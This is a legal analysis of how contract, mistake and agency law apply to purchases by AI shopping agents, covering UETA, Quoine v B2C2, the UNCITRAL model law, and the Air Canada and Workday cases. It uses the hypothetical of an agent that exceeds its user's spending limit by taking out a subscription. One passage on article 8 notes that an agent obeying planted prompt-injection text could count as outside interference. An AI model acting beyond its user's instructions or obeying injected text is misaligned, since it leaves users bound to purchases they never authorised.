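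The authors thought that a simple program's fixed instructions contain the trader's intention, much as a vending machine contains its owner's intention to sell drinks at a certain price. They did not think this was true of a program that alters its own instructions. This weakens part of the drafters' comment on section 14, where intention comes from programming and use. For Ana's agent, intention would have to come mostly from use. UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, has since raised the same difficulty about tracing an autonomous system's output to "the will of a particular party".

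Allen and Widdison considered making the computer a legal person, but this would require a register to identify each machine, and traders could get the same certainty more cheaply by signing an agreement beforehand. Treating the computer as a passive tool, like a telephone or fax machine, would be simpler. This requires no change to contract law and puts the risk of a strange order on the person who chose to use the machine and can best control it.

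They cite *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972) as an example of a court reasoning this way. A motorist let his car insurance lapse, killed a pedestrian, and then asked State Farm to reinstate the policy retroactively. The company's clerks had no way to enter the accident into the computer, which later sent him a notice that he was covered. A federal appeals court held State Farm to the notice, attributing the mistake to the people who had failed to give the computer the information.

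But Allen and Widdison also called the tool approach "unnecessarily harsh". If a vending machine drops two drinks for the price of one, the buyer can't claim that the owner has decided to halve the price. When the other party knows, or should know, that the machine's output is not what its user wants, that party can avoid the loss more easily. The commissioners quoted the article's prediction but started from the approach it had criticised. They softened that approach by leaving the law of mistake in place, which gives courts some way to deal with such errors.

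The article suggested that, besides treating the computer as a tool, a court could uphold these contracts by relying on the user's general intention to be bound by whatever her computer agrees to, much as people are bound by contracts they sign without reading. It acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because someone who signs an unread contract at least knows that she is making one. Ana is somewhere in between, since she knew a purchase was coming but not a subscription. The article also suggested that courts or legislatures could refuse to apply a presumption of intent against consumers. Sections 9 and 14 of the Act contain no such exception.

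Ian Kerr, then a law professor at the University of Western Ontario, criticised the rule within months of its approval. *Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr, 1999) objects that section 9 would hold people to whatever their programs did, including things they had never foreseen or authorised, and calls this "highly problematic". Kerr worried less about malfunctions than about programs that worked properly but unpredictably, which is a fair description of what happened to Ana. He expected merchants to avoid electronic agents if the law gave the software unlimited power to bind them.

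Kerr favoured borrowing from the law of agency, under which a legal agent's power to bind the principal depends on authority. Since software isn't a legal person, he thought legislatures would have to provide for this expressly. According to New America's *Smart Rules for Smart Contracts*, Lauren Henry Scholz later argued in *Algorithmic Contracts* that courts can apply agency principles to contracts made by algorithms.

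Kerr found one better provision in a companion draft on software and digital information, which the commissioners took up at the same 1999 meeting in Denver. Under that draft, dealings between electronic agents did not produce a contract if they resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake or the like", though nobody had defined an electronic mistake. This weakens Ana's case a little, because the commissioners knew how to write an exception for a program's own mistakes and UETA has no equivalent. She can still seek a remedy under the general law, because the commissioners left such mistakes to it.

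### What Ana agreed to

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can "probably" make binding purchases for their users under UETA. That conclusion is surely right for the first cartridge, which was within Ana's limit.

The subscription is a harder case. Courts usually judge agreement by how a party's words and conduct would look to a reasonable person on the other side. The store received an order for monthly toner from an existing account with a valid card, and many people buy toner this way. A household order for 1,000 cartridges would have given the store an obvious reason to suspect a mistake, but this order didn't, so Allen and Widdison's exception for the vending machine doesn't help Ana much on these facts.

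Ana can point out that the carmaker's computer orders parts within limits that the carmaker set, while her agent went beyond hers. But the store never saw the instruction that set her limits. The Future of Privacy Forum describes technical protocols that show a merchant how far an AI agent's authority extends. If the order had included a message limiting Ana's agent to one purchase of up to $60, the store would have had good reason to question a recurring charge, and her case would be much stronger even though her instruction to the agent was the same.

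How the store presented the terms also matters, because section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. If the store buried the subscription in small print, a human shopper might also have a defence. If it displayed the terms plainly, only the agent processed them, not Ana. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* says it is unclear whether a retailer meets its disclosure duties by informing the AI agent instead of the person. It predicts that courts will extend UETA and E-SIGN to AI agents but warns retailers that some purchases may not be enforceable.

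Ana's actions after she notices the charges could settle whether the contract binds her. If she keeps the subscription and uses the toner, the store can argue that she ratified the purchase, meaning she approved it after the fact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) lists ratification among the existing doctrines that could bind companies to deals their AI agents negotiate, and a store can make the same argument against a consumer.

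### Whose mistakes section 10 covers

Section 10(2) lets an individual avoid being bound by an error she makes in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person" if that program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other party that she did not intend to be bound and take reasonable steps to return anything she received, which she must not have used or benefited from. A store can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

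The rule would most obviously apply to a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website with no confirmation page. The drafters hoped it would encourage businesses to show customers the whole order and ask them to approve it.

Ana's own agent handled the store's checkout, so she made no slip there herself. The drafters' comment doesn't help her, because it limits the right to "human error on the part of an individual" and classes an electronic agent's error as a "system error". Unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the general law of mistake applies, as it did to trades between programs in the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2*.

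One of the drafters' examples closely resembles the toner order. A buyer sends an order for 100 widgets, and the buyer's own computer system changes it to 1,000. Section 10 covers this change, but the individual's special right to cancel does not apply. Ana may be in a slightly worse position than the widget buyer, who at least wrote a correct order. Her agent wrote the order itself, and the store received exactly what the agent sent, so there may have been no error "in a transmission". Under the comments, the law of mistake also governs errors outside transmission.

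The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section more generously, saying that individuals may avoid purchases made by AI shopping agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even one of their own. It therefore recommends that providers add confirmation prompts, alerts and spending limits, so that fewer purchases can be canceled. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) makes a similar argument, with the example of a shopping agent that leaves its user paying for 100 self-heating mugs. On this reading, Ana can probably cancel if her own agent didn't ask her about the subscription first.

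This is attractive as policy because the provider can add a confirmation prompt far more easily than Ana can supervise each click, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "of another person". Ana could argue that the agent is the provider's, and that her vague instruction was an error she made in dealing with it. But the section would then let her cancel a record that the provider received, whereas she wants her money back from the store. The store could also argue that, having kept some of the toner the agent bought, Ana can't claim that the agent was the provider's when it bought the toner she didn't want.

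Another argument applies the drafters' tool theory to errors. If everything the agent does is Ana's act under section 9, then its error at the checkout is hers too, and she made it while dealing with the store's website, which is plainly another person's electronic agent. This fits the text better than the Future of Privacy Forum's reading does, and it would, unusually, make attribution help the user. The drafters' limit to human error still counts against it. So does the wording, because section 10(2) protects only an "individual" who made the error, whereas section 9 applies to any "person", including a company.

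If a court accepted the argument anyway, Ana would still have to meet the conditions for canceling. She could still qualify even if she noticed the error only after three charges, because the duty to act promptly starts when she learns of it. She would probably have to send back the spare cartridges unopened. If she had installed the first one, the store could say that she had used part of what she received and lost the right to cancel. She could answer that the error did not include the first cartridge.

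A confirmation page would be a bigger obstacle. Suppose the store showed the monthly charge on a final page and Ana's agent clicked "confirm". Section 10(2) does not expressly require a human to see the page. If Ana claims the agent's error as her own, she can't easily deny that the agent's chance to correct it was also hers. Many online stores show an order summary before payment, so an argument like Ana's might rarely succeed.

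Section 10(1) has received less attention than the rest of section 10, but it most clearly covers an AI agent's own mistakes. If the parties agree to use a security procedure that detects errors and only one of them follows it, that party can cancel an order whose error the procedure would have caught. The drafters noted that this covers both human and machine errors. If Ana and the store had agreed to check each order against a spending limit that her agent supplied, and the store had skipped the check, she could cancel an order over the limit without anyone having to decide whose error it was. The protocols that the Future of Privacy Forum describes might eventually serve as such procedures, but only if the stores agree to use them.

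### No ruling yet on an AI agent's contract

No reported court decision seems to apply these sections to an AI agent of this kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* observed in October 2025 that courts had "yet to apply common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems". In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit called Comet's Assistant a tool and not a person, in language much like Comment 5's. But the court was interpreting a hacking statute, and using a tool to enter a website does not establish that the user agreed to everything the tool bought there.

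Commentators disagree about how much courts will be able to do with the old rules. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a contract scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* in 2026. According to the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect courts to use doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous AI agents, with results likely to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. They would rather have the companies building these systems, and the institutions that support them, work out the legal arrangements in advance. The association has an interest in that conclusion because its business is resolving disputes.

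A research project described in Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the opposite hypothesis, that lawyers can "easily" use UETA, E-SIGN and similar laws to address many of the crucial problems. The toner example partly supports both views. Since 1999, UETA has provided a clear answer to the claim that software can't make a contract, but it helps much less when an agent misreads its user, a problem that other law mostly governs.

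Consumer Finance Monitor reports that McCormack and Hoffman also discussed how difficult it can be to prove what an AI agent agreed to, and the need for reliable records. Ana has her instruction and the store has its order, but they may both lack a record of the screen on which the agent chose monthly delivery. If that record exists, the provider probably has it. UETA lets a court admit electronic records as evidence, but it does not require anyone to record an agent's screens.

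They also raised the possibility of class actions over errors that AI agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions. Ana is unlikely to sue over $98 when she can ask her bank to reverse the charges. But if her agent's model treats "under $60" as a limit on each payment, it has probably done the same for many other users, and their combined claims might be large enough to take to court.

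## Quoine v. B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other

UETA leaves most errors by a buyer's own software to the general law of mistake. Under that law, the outcome usually depends on whether the other party knew of the mistake, which is hard to determine when both sides used programs and nobody was watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was, as far as its judges knew, the first case to raise this problem in algorithmic trading. A four-to-one majority decided it by looking at what the programmer had known. The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. UNCITRAL has since written a model law that also covers non-deterministic programs.

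### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to trade with. Quoine's Quoter Program set its prices using data from other exchanges and, by the company's own estimate, made about 98% of the market-making trades. B2C2, an English company, was another market-maker on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its trading software.

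The trouble took six days to develop:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin. It gave no warning, because its error notifications were off.
2. Traders gradually used up the existing orders, and by 19 April few were left.
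3. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed Ethereum from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their positions against the depleted list of orders and flagged them as unlikely to repay. It then automatically bought Ethereum on their behalf at the best price available.
4. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had given it a fallback figure, or "deep price", of 10 Bitcoin for 1 Ethereum, so that it could keep running if there were too few orders to use. It now offered Ethereum at about that price, and the exchange matched these offers with the forced purchases.

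The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin for 1 Ethereum, so a price of 10 Bitcoin was 250 times the market rate. Over thirteen trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 Ethereum for 3,092.517116 Bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.4 Bitcoin, so it gained roughly 3,080. The buyers didn't have enough Bitcoin to cover the trades. The exchange had sold about 3,000 Bitcoin on behalf of one of them, Pulsar, which owned around 13.5.

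Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6.15 with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine considered the prices highly abnormal. With strong encouragement from Pulsar, it cancelled the trades that day and moved the coins back, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's first difficulty was that, under its contract with users, a filled order was "irreversible". It pointed to a risk statement on its website, where it had warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that this statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without telling users that their terms had changed. The majority added that the clause covered prices the system had got wrong, whereas B2C2's software had quoted the price that Boonen gave it. Quoine also asked the court to read in an unwritten right to cancel abnormal trades,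 but such a right would have contradicted the word "irreversible". Because these arguments failed, Quoine had to rely on the doctrine of mistake.

### What the law of mistake requires

Singapore law has two rules on unilateral mistake, where only one party is mistaken. Under the common law, there is no contract if that party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew it. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results, a court can set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other party knew or should have known, because otherwise anyone could escape a bad deal by claiming to have misunderstood it.

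The common-law rule covers mistakes about what the parties promised, but not about other facts. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, believing they were old. The trainer was bound even if the farmer realised he had made this mistake, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whose commentary on the trial the court quoted, argued that someone who doesn't know her program has just made a contract can't know that the other side has made a mistake in it. Taken literally, the doctrine would never apply against anyone who traded by algorithm, however obvious the error.

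### What the programmer knew

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, avoided that result by looking at the programmer. A deterministic program does only what someone has set it to do, so a court can trace its output to the person who programmed it. The court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to profit from the mistake.

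The programmer doesn't have to foresee the particular mistake. His knowledge also counts up to the moment the programs make the contract, so a trader who discovers a fault and leaves the software running to profit from it can't rely on his innocence when he wrote the code.

Boonen knew too little to meet this test. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he hadn't considered what would happen to customers trading with borrowed money. His email didn't matter because it showed what he thought after he had seen the trades.

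The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake. Both programs had worked as intended, and the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly too. Like the trainer's belief about the oats, this was a mistaken assumption behind the contract.

Quoine had asked the judges to consider whether the traders would have agreed to these prices if they had met on the floor of an exchange. The majority called this scenario "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

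The size of the windfall makes this argument look weaker than it is. Automated markets would work badly if traders could reopen deals that seemed unreasonable the next day, especially because a program may resell within minutes what it has bought. B2C2's software sold slightly under a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Quoine had also caused the fault, and it could have written a clear cancellation clause and told its users about it.

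Quoine therefore lost the contract claim, but it won on a separate claim that it had held the Bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the coins because Bitcoin had become much more expensive, and he left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the Singapore court, agreed that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel and that the case did not fit the common-law rule. But he described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening. He thought such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did as soon as he looked.

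He thought the majority's approach demanded too much. Quoine would have had to show either that Boonen foresaw these particular trades, which was impossible, or that he believed every conceivable trade at 10 Bitcoin would be a mistake. Both tests leave out the state of the market at the time of the trades, which is normally the best evidence of whether a price is an error.

Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable. He put more weight on the fact that Quoine could reverse the trades without harming B2C2 or any innocent third party. (Nobody had argued that B2C2's resales prevented this.)

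His result seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 lost nothing by giving back a profit that its own director had attributed to a breakdown. It is less clear how his test would apply to a price three times the market rate, about which reasonable traders might disagree. But he would have granted relief only where a fundamental error was the obvious explanation, so most trades that were merely surprising would stand.

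### A choice that nobody programmed

The majority tied its test to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had said that the law would need to develop, especially for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own". The test is hard to apply to AI agents mainly because no person chooses their answers in advance. That would still be true if engineers removed the random element from how a model picks its words, so that it gave nearly the same answer every time. Nobody at Ana's provider typed a rule telling her agent to select monthly delivery, whereas Boonen typed the number 10 himself.

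This matters less for Ana's toner than one might expect, because the legal test is what the other party, the store, knew, and the store's checkout is presumably ordinary software. A court could ask why the checkout's designers offered the subscription as they did. If they made monthly delivery the default because they had noticed that AI agents tend to leave it selected, Ana would have a decent argument that they were exploiting mistakes. The store could still say that some customers want monthly toner, so it didn't know that only mistaken customers would accept.

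Her agent placed an order marked "monthly". At common law, the store could also argue that her real mistake was assuming that the agent would understand her, much as Pulsar had assumed that the exchange would work.

The test is even harder to apply when the AI agent's user benefits. Suppose a bug in a store's pricing software lists a $490 printer at $4.90. Ana has asked her agent to buy a cheap printer, and it buys this one while she is asleep. She didn't know the price, and the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the store. The model may have processed the prices at five other shops, and its log may even contain the words "$4.90 looks like an error."

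The case would be easier if Ana had told the agent to look for pricing errors. The majority counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, so she would lose. If the provider had built the agent to hunt for errors, its engineers would have the guilty knowledge, but it isn't obvious that their knowledge should count against Ana. This question did not arise in *Quoine* because the programmer was B2C2's own director, whereas most people who use AI agents have no connection with the people who built them.

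If neither Ana nor the provider had pricing errors in mind, no person knew anything relevant, and Ana would keep the bargain under the majority's test. Low and Mik had warned about this immunity. A court could instead treat the line in the agent's log as something Ana knew, but it would need a new reason, because the majority looked for knowledge only in people.

Mance's test is easier to apply here. Any reasonable shopper who saw a $490 printer on sale for $4.90 would suspect an error, and a court can find this without working out how the model reached its choice. That is a good reason to prefer his approach for AI agents, even if the majority was right about B2C2. The majority thought existing law was adequate for now and left any fundamental redesign to legislators.

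### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The most developed proposal for legislators is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for states that want to enact it. The commission adopted the text in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in a resolution passed without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

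The law expressly covers systems that work in a "deterministic or non-deterministic manner". According to the guide, AI systems differ from other automated systems because they pursue preset objectives rather than just carrying out preset actions. Like UETA's drafters, UNCITRAL calls automated systems tools with no independent will, but it did not assume they can only follow preset programming.

Under Article 7, if the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". That person can't avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

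The guide explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It suggests considering:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating settings and the action itself
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade customs and the parties' past practice

For the toner order, most of these factors favour attributing the agent's actions to Ana. She set the agent to work, and she wanted the toner. Control is more evenly divided, since she set the price limit but the provider determined most of the agent's behaviour. She might argue that she used the system "for that purpose" only to buy a single cartridge, not to take out a subscription. But that is close to arguing that the outcome was unexpected, and under the guide she need not have been aware of the individual steps.

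Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other law, and the guide says the model law does not affect any claim a user may have against the company that supplied the system. UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that the parties programmed or operated their own systems, but the model law recognises that they often use somebody else's and have little control over it.

### When the other side can't rely on the action

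Article 8 then softens the result. It is optional, because some of those involved in drafting thought that existing contract law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. Under article 8, the other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The person to whom the law attributes the action "could not reasonably have expected" it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

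The rule covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. Prompt injection seems to count as interference, so article 8 could help a user whose agent obeyed planted text, if the store had reason to suspect something was wrong.

According to the guide, a successful claim under article 8 can reject particular terms instead of cancelling the whole contract. Ana could in principle keep the first cartridge for $49 and reject the monthly deliveries, which would fit her complaint better than voiding the entire order.

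She would probably fail on the second condition, though, because the store had no reason to suspect a mistake. The first condition is uncertain too. Under the guide, it depends on what a user could reasonably have expected, and information about how the system works may count. If it becomes common knowledge that AI agents often depart from their instructions, a store could argue that users should expect some departures. Oddly, users of unreliable agents would then have less protection than users of reliable ones, although this might encourage people to choose their agents carefully.

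For the $4.90 printer, article 8 would protect the store. The store couldn't reasonably have expected its pricing software to produce that price, and Ana should have known this, at least once she saw the order. But the guide only specifies when to judge the mistaken party's expectations, which is the moment the system acts, and not when the other party must have had the relevant knowledge. If a court looks at the moment of the contract, it faces the same problem as the judges in *Quoine*, because Ana was asleep. If it looks at the moment when someone tries to enforce the contract, Ana plainly knows by then that the price was wrong, as Boonen did by 6.15 in the morning.

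The later moment fits the text better, because article 8 concerns whether a party may "rely on" an action, and people usually rely on an action after it has happened. Reading it that way would also bring the law close to Mance's view.

UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish what a person knew or intended when a system acted for her. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which she put it into operation, which resembles the majority's approach in Singapore. The drafters dropped the idea because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and they left judges to identify the relevant factors. So even a state that enacts every article will not have fully settled whose knowledge counts.

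Article 8 might not have changed the outcome for Quoine anyway. It applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties", and according to the guide, a trading platform's rules can contain such an agreement. B2C2 could have pointed to the exchange's rule that filled orders were irreversible. A store could try the same with a clause in its terms and conditions, but consumer protection law overrides the model law and might stop it.

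### No known enactments

No state seems to have enacted the model law. The overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September includes model laws only up to 2022 and does not cover this one, so it could have missed a recent enactment. Two years is not long for a model law. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time the commission adopted the new one.

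The rules may also spread through the Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade, which includes automated contracting. The Cambridge International Law Journal dates the model law to 2025. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

Businesses can also write rules into their contracts without waiting for a legislature. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose at the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute has not yet approved them. For consumers such as Ana, the institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants in 2025.

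## Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software: what agency law says

UETA and the UNCITRAL model law both treat software as a tool of the person who uses it. Kerr wanted to borrow instead from agency law, the rules on people who act for other people. Two decisions from 2024 came close to addressing whether agency law should apply to software. A Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as simply part of the airline's website. An American judge let a claim proceed that Workday itself was the legal agent of the employers who used its screening software.

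### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. An employee said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund of the difference on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

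In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be $10 short.)

Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called the argument remarkable. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are generally liable for what their employees tell customers at work. Rivers thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot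 or a static page.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find both that the chatbot's words were attributable to Air Canada and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used. It said Moffatt could have found the right answer on the page the chatbot linked to, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A deployer that had tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defence.

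### Workday's screening software

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that nobody read it.

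Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and that it was only a software vendor. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company is an agent in this sense if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation.

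Lin did not think every software vendor would qualify as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the employer has made the choice, and the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent. The same goes for the email service that delivers the rejections. Workday's software, however, allegedly takes part in choosing whom to reject. An AI agent differs from a browser in much the same way, because it can make some of the choices itself.

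She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employers using the tool could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the design. If they didn't know, it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

The legal agent in this theory is Workday, the company, although Lin did at one point write of delegating functions to "an automated agent". Delegating to Workday does not relieve the employers of their own responsibility. The ruling is therefore compatible with *Moffatt*, where nobody asked who had built the chatbot. A deployer remains responsible for its software, and the provider may be liable too.

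Lin's reasoning departs from ordinary agency law on control. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors were not liable as their employer's agents, partly because employers already control them closely. Lin distinguished Workday partly because its customers allegedly did not closely control it or its tools. Weak control therefore counted in favour of liability, whereas at common law it counts against finding an agency relationship. This makes sense under statutes meant to leave no gaps in protection, but it makes the ruling harder to apply to an ordinary purchase like Ana's.

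The 2024 ruling decided only that the claim could proceed. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. She allowed the claims of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

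Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. Lin held that the federal age law's ban on disparate impact protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held an agent's liability under that law to be direct, so Workday would answer for its own part in the hiring process whether or not its customers were liable.

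More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could assess agency only job by job. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the software may never have scored many of these applicants. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found, on the evidence, that Workday was anyone's agent.

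### How agency works between people

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), both the principal and the agent must consent to an agency relationship. They need no written contract, and the relationship can be agency even if they call it something else.

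Suppose Ana asks Ben, who works in her office, to reorder toner for under $60, and he agrees. Ben is now her legal agent for that errand. Whether his purchase binds her depends on his authority, which comes in two main forms.

Ben has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes Ana wants, based on what she has said and done. This includes implied authority to settle details she left out. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who must get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. The agent may reasonably choose UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75 if mail delivery has been unreliable. If he spends $150, he has probably exceeded his authority and owes the principal the extra $50.

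Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes because of the principal's own words or conduct. If Ana has sent Ben to buy from the same store for years, the store can assume he still has her permission, even if she has privately told him to stop. Ben can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

The rule can be hard on principals. *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a textbook chapter, describes a case involving Allen Funt, host of the television series *Candid Camera*. His production company had certified to its bank that its accountant could use the company's accounts, and for several years the accountant wrote cheques to himself. The company sued the bank for negligence, but a New York court dismissed the claim.

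A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act, expressly or by keeping the benefits once she knows the important facts. She normally has to accept the whole transaction, so Ana could not ratify an introductory discount and reject the subscription that came with it.

An agent owes the principal several duties in return. The duty of loyalty means Ben must put Ana's interests first. An agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000 can't keep the difference, as Riedl and Desai point out. Ben must also use the care and skill of a competent agent in his position, follow Ana's lawful instructions, and tell her what she would want to know, such as that the toner comes with a subscription. If Ana loses money because he breaches these duties, she can claim it from him.

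Other rules cover injuries to outsiders. An employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. The employer is not liable if the employee was on "a frolic of his own", a phrase from *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English case about a pedestrian knocked down by a horse and cart. A small detour usually remains within the scope of the job, but a trip for purely personal reasons does not.

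Courts disagree about when an employer is liable for an employee's acts. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman returning to his ship turned some valves and flooded the drydock that held the ship. A federal appeals court held the government liable because it was foreseeable that crew members coming and going might cause damage.

Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that principals should bear such losses because the law lets them act through other people and they chose to do so. Her reasoning seems to apply equally well to someone who acts through software.

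### A tool has no authority to exceed

Under the Restatement, though, only a person can be a principal or an agent, so software cannot be an agent. Powell explains in an article on AI and legal personhood that computer programs are instead instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned. The drafters limited this to computer programs "at present", and UETA's comments include a similar caution.

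This can leave the user of software worse off than the employer of a person. Suppose Ben phones a store that has never dealt with Ana, says he is calling for her, and signs her up for monthly toner. Ana's instruction to "reorder toner for under $60" most naturally means one purchase, so Ben probably had no actual authority to subscribe. Ana has done nothing to make the store think otherwise, so the subscription does not bind her unless she ratifies it. The store can pursue Ben, because someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so.

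If Ana's AI agent takes out the same subscription, she can't make that argument, because the software is her instrument and an instrument has no authority to exceed. She has to rely on the law of mistake, what the store knew, and how it displayed the terms, none of which helps her much on these facts.

She also loses her claim against the agent. If Ben's history with the store bound her to the subscription, she could still ask him for the $98, whereas the software has no money. She may have a claim against the software's provider, but the provider wrote the terms of service and may have used them to limit what it owes her.

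The comparison is less favourable to Ben's employer if he orders online with Ana's password. The store would then think it was dealing with Ana, and a court might well hold her to the order because she let him use her account. AI agents often use their users' accounts in the same way, so some of Ana's disadvantage comes from her agent acting under her name without the store knowing. She would have that disadvantage even if the agent were human.

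In other situations, the user of software is better off. The law normally treats a principal as knowing what an agent learns on the job. If Ben had bought the $490 printer for $4.90 and realised that the price was a mistake, the law would treat Ana as if she had realised it too. She could then lose the printer under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, whereas she might keep it if her AI agent had bought it.

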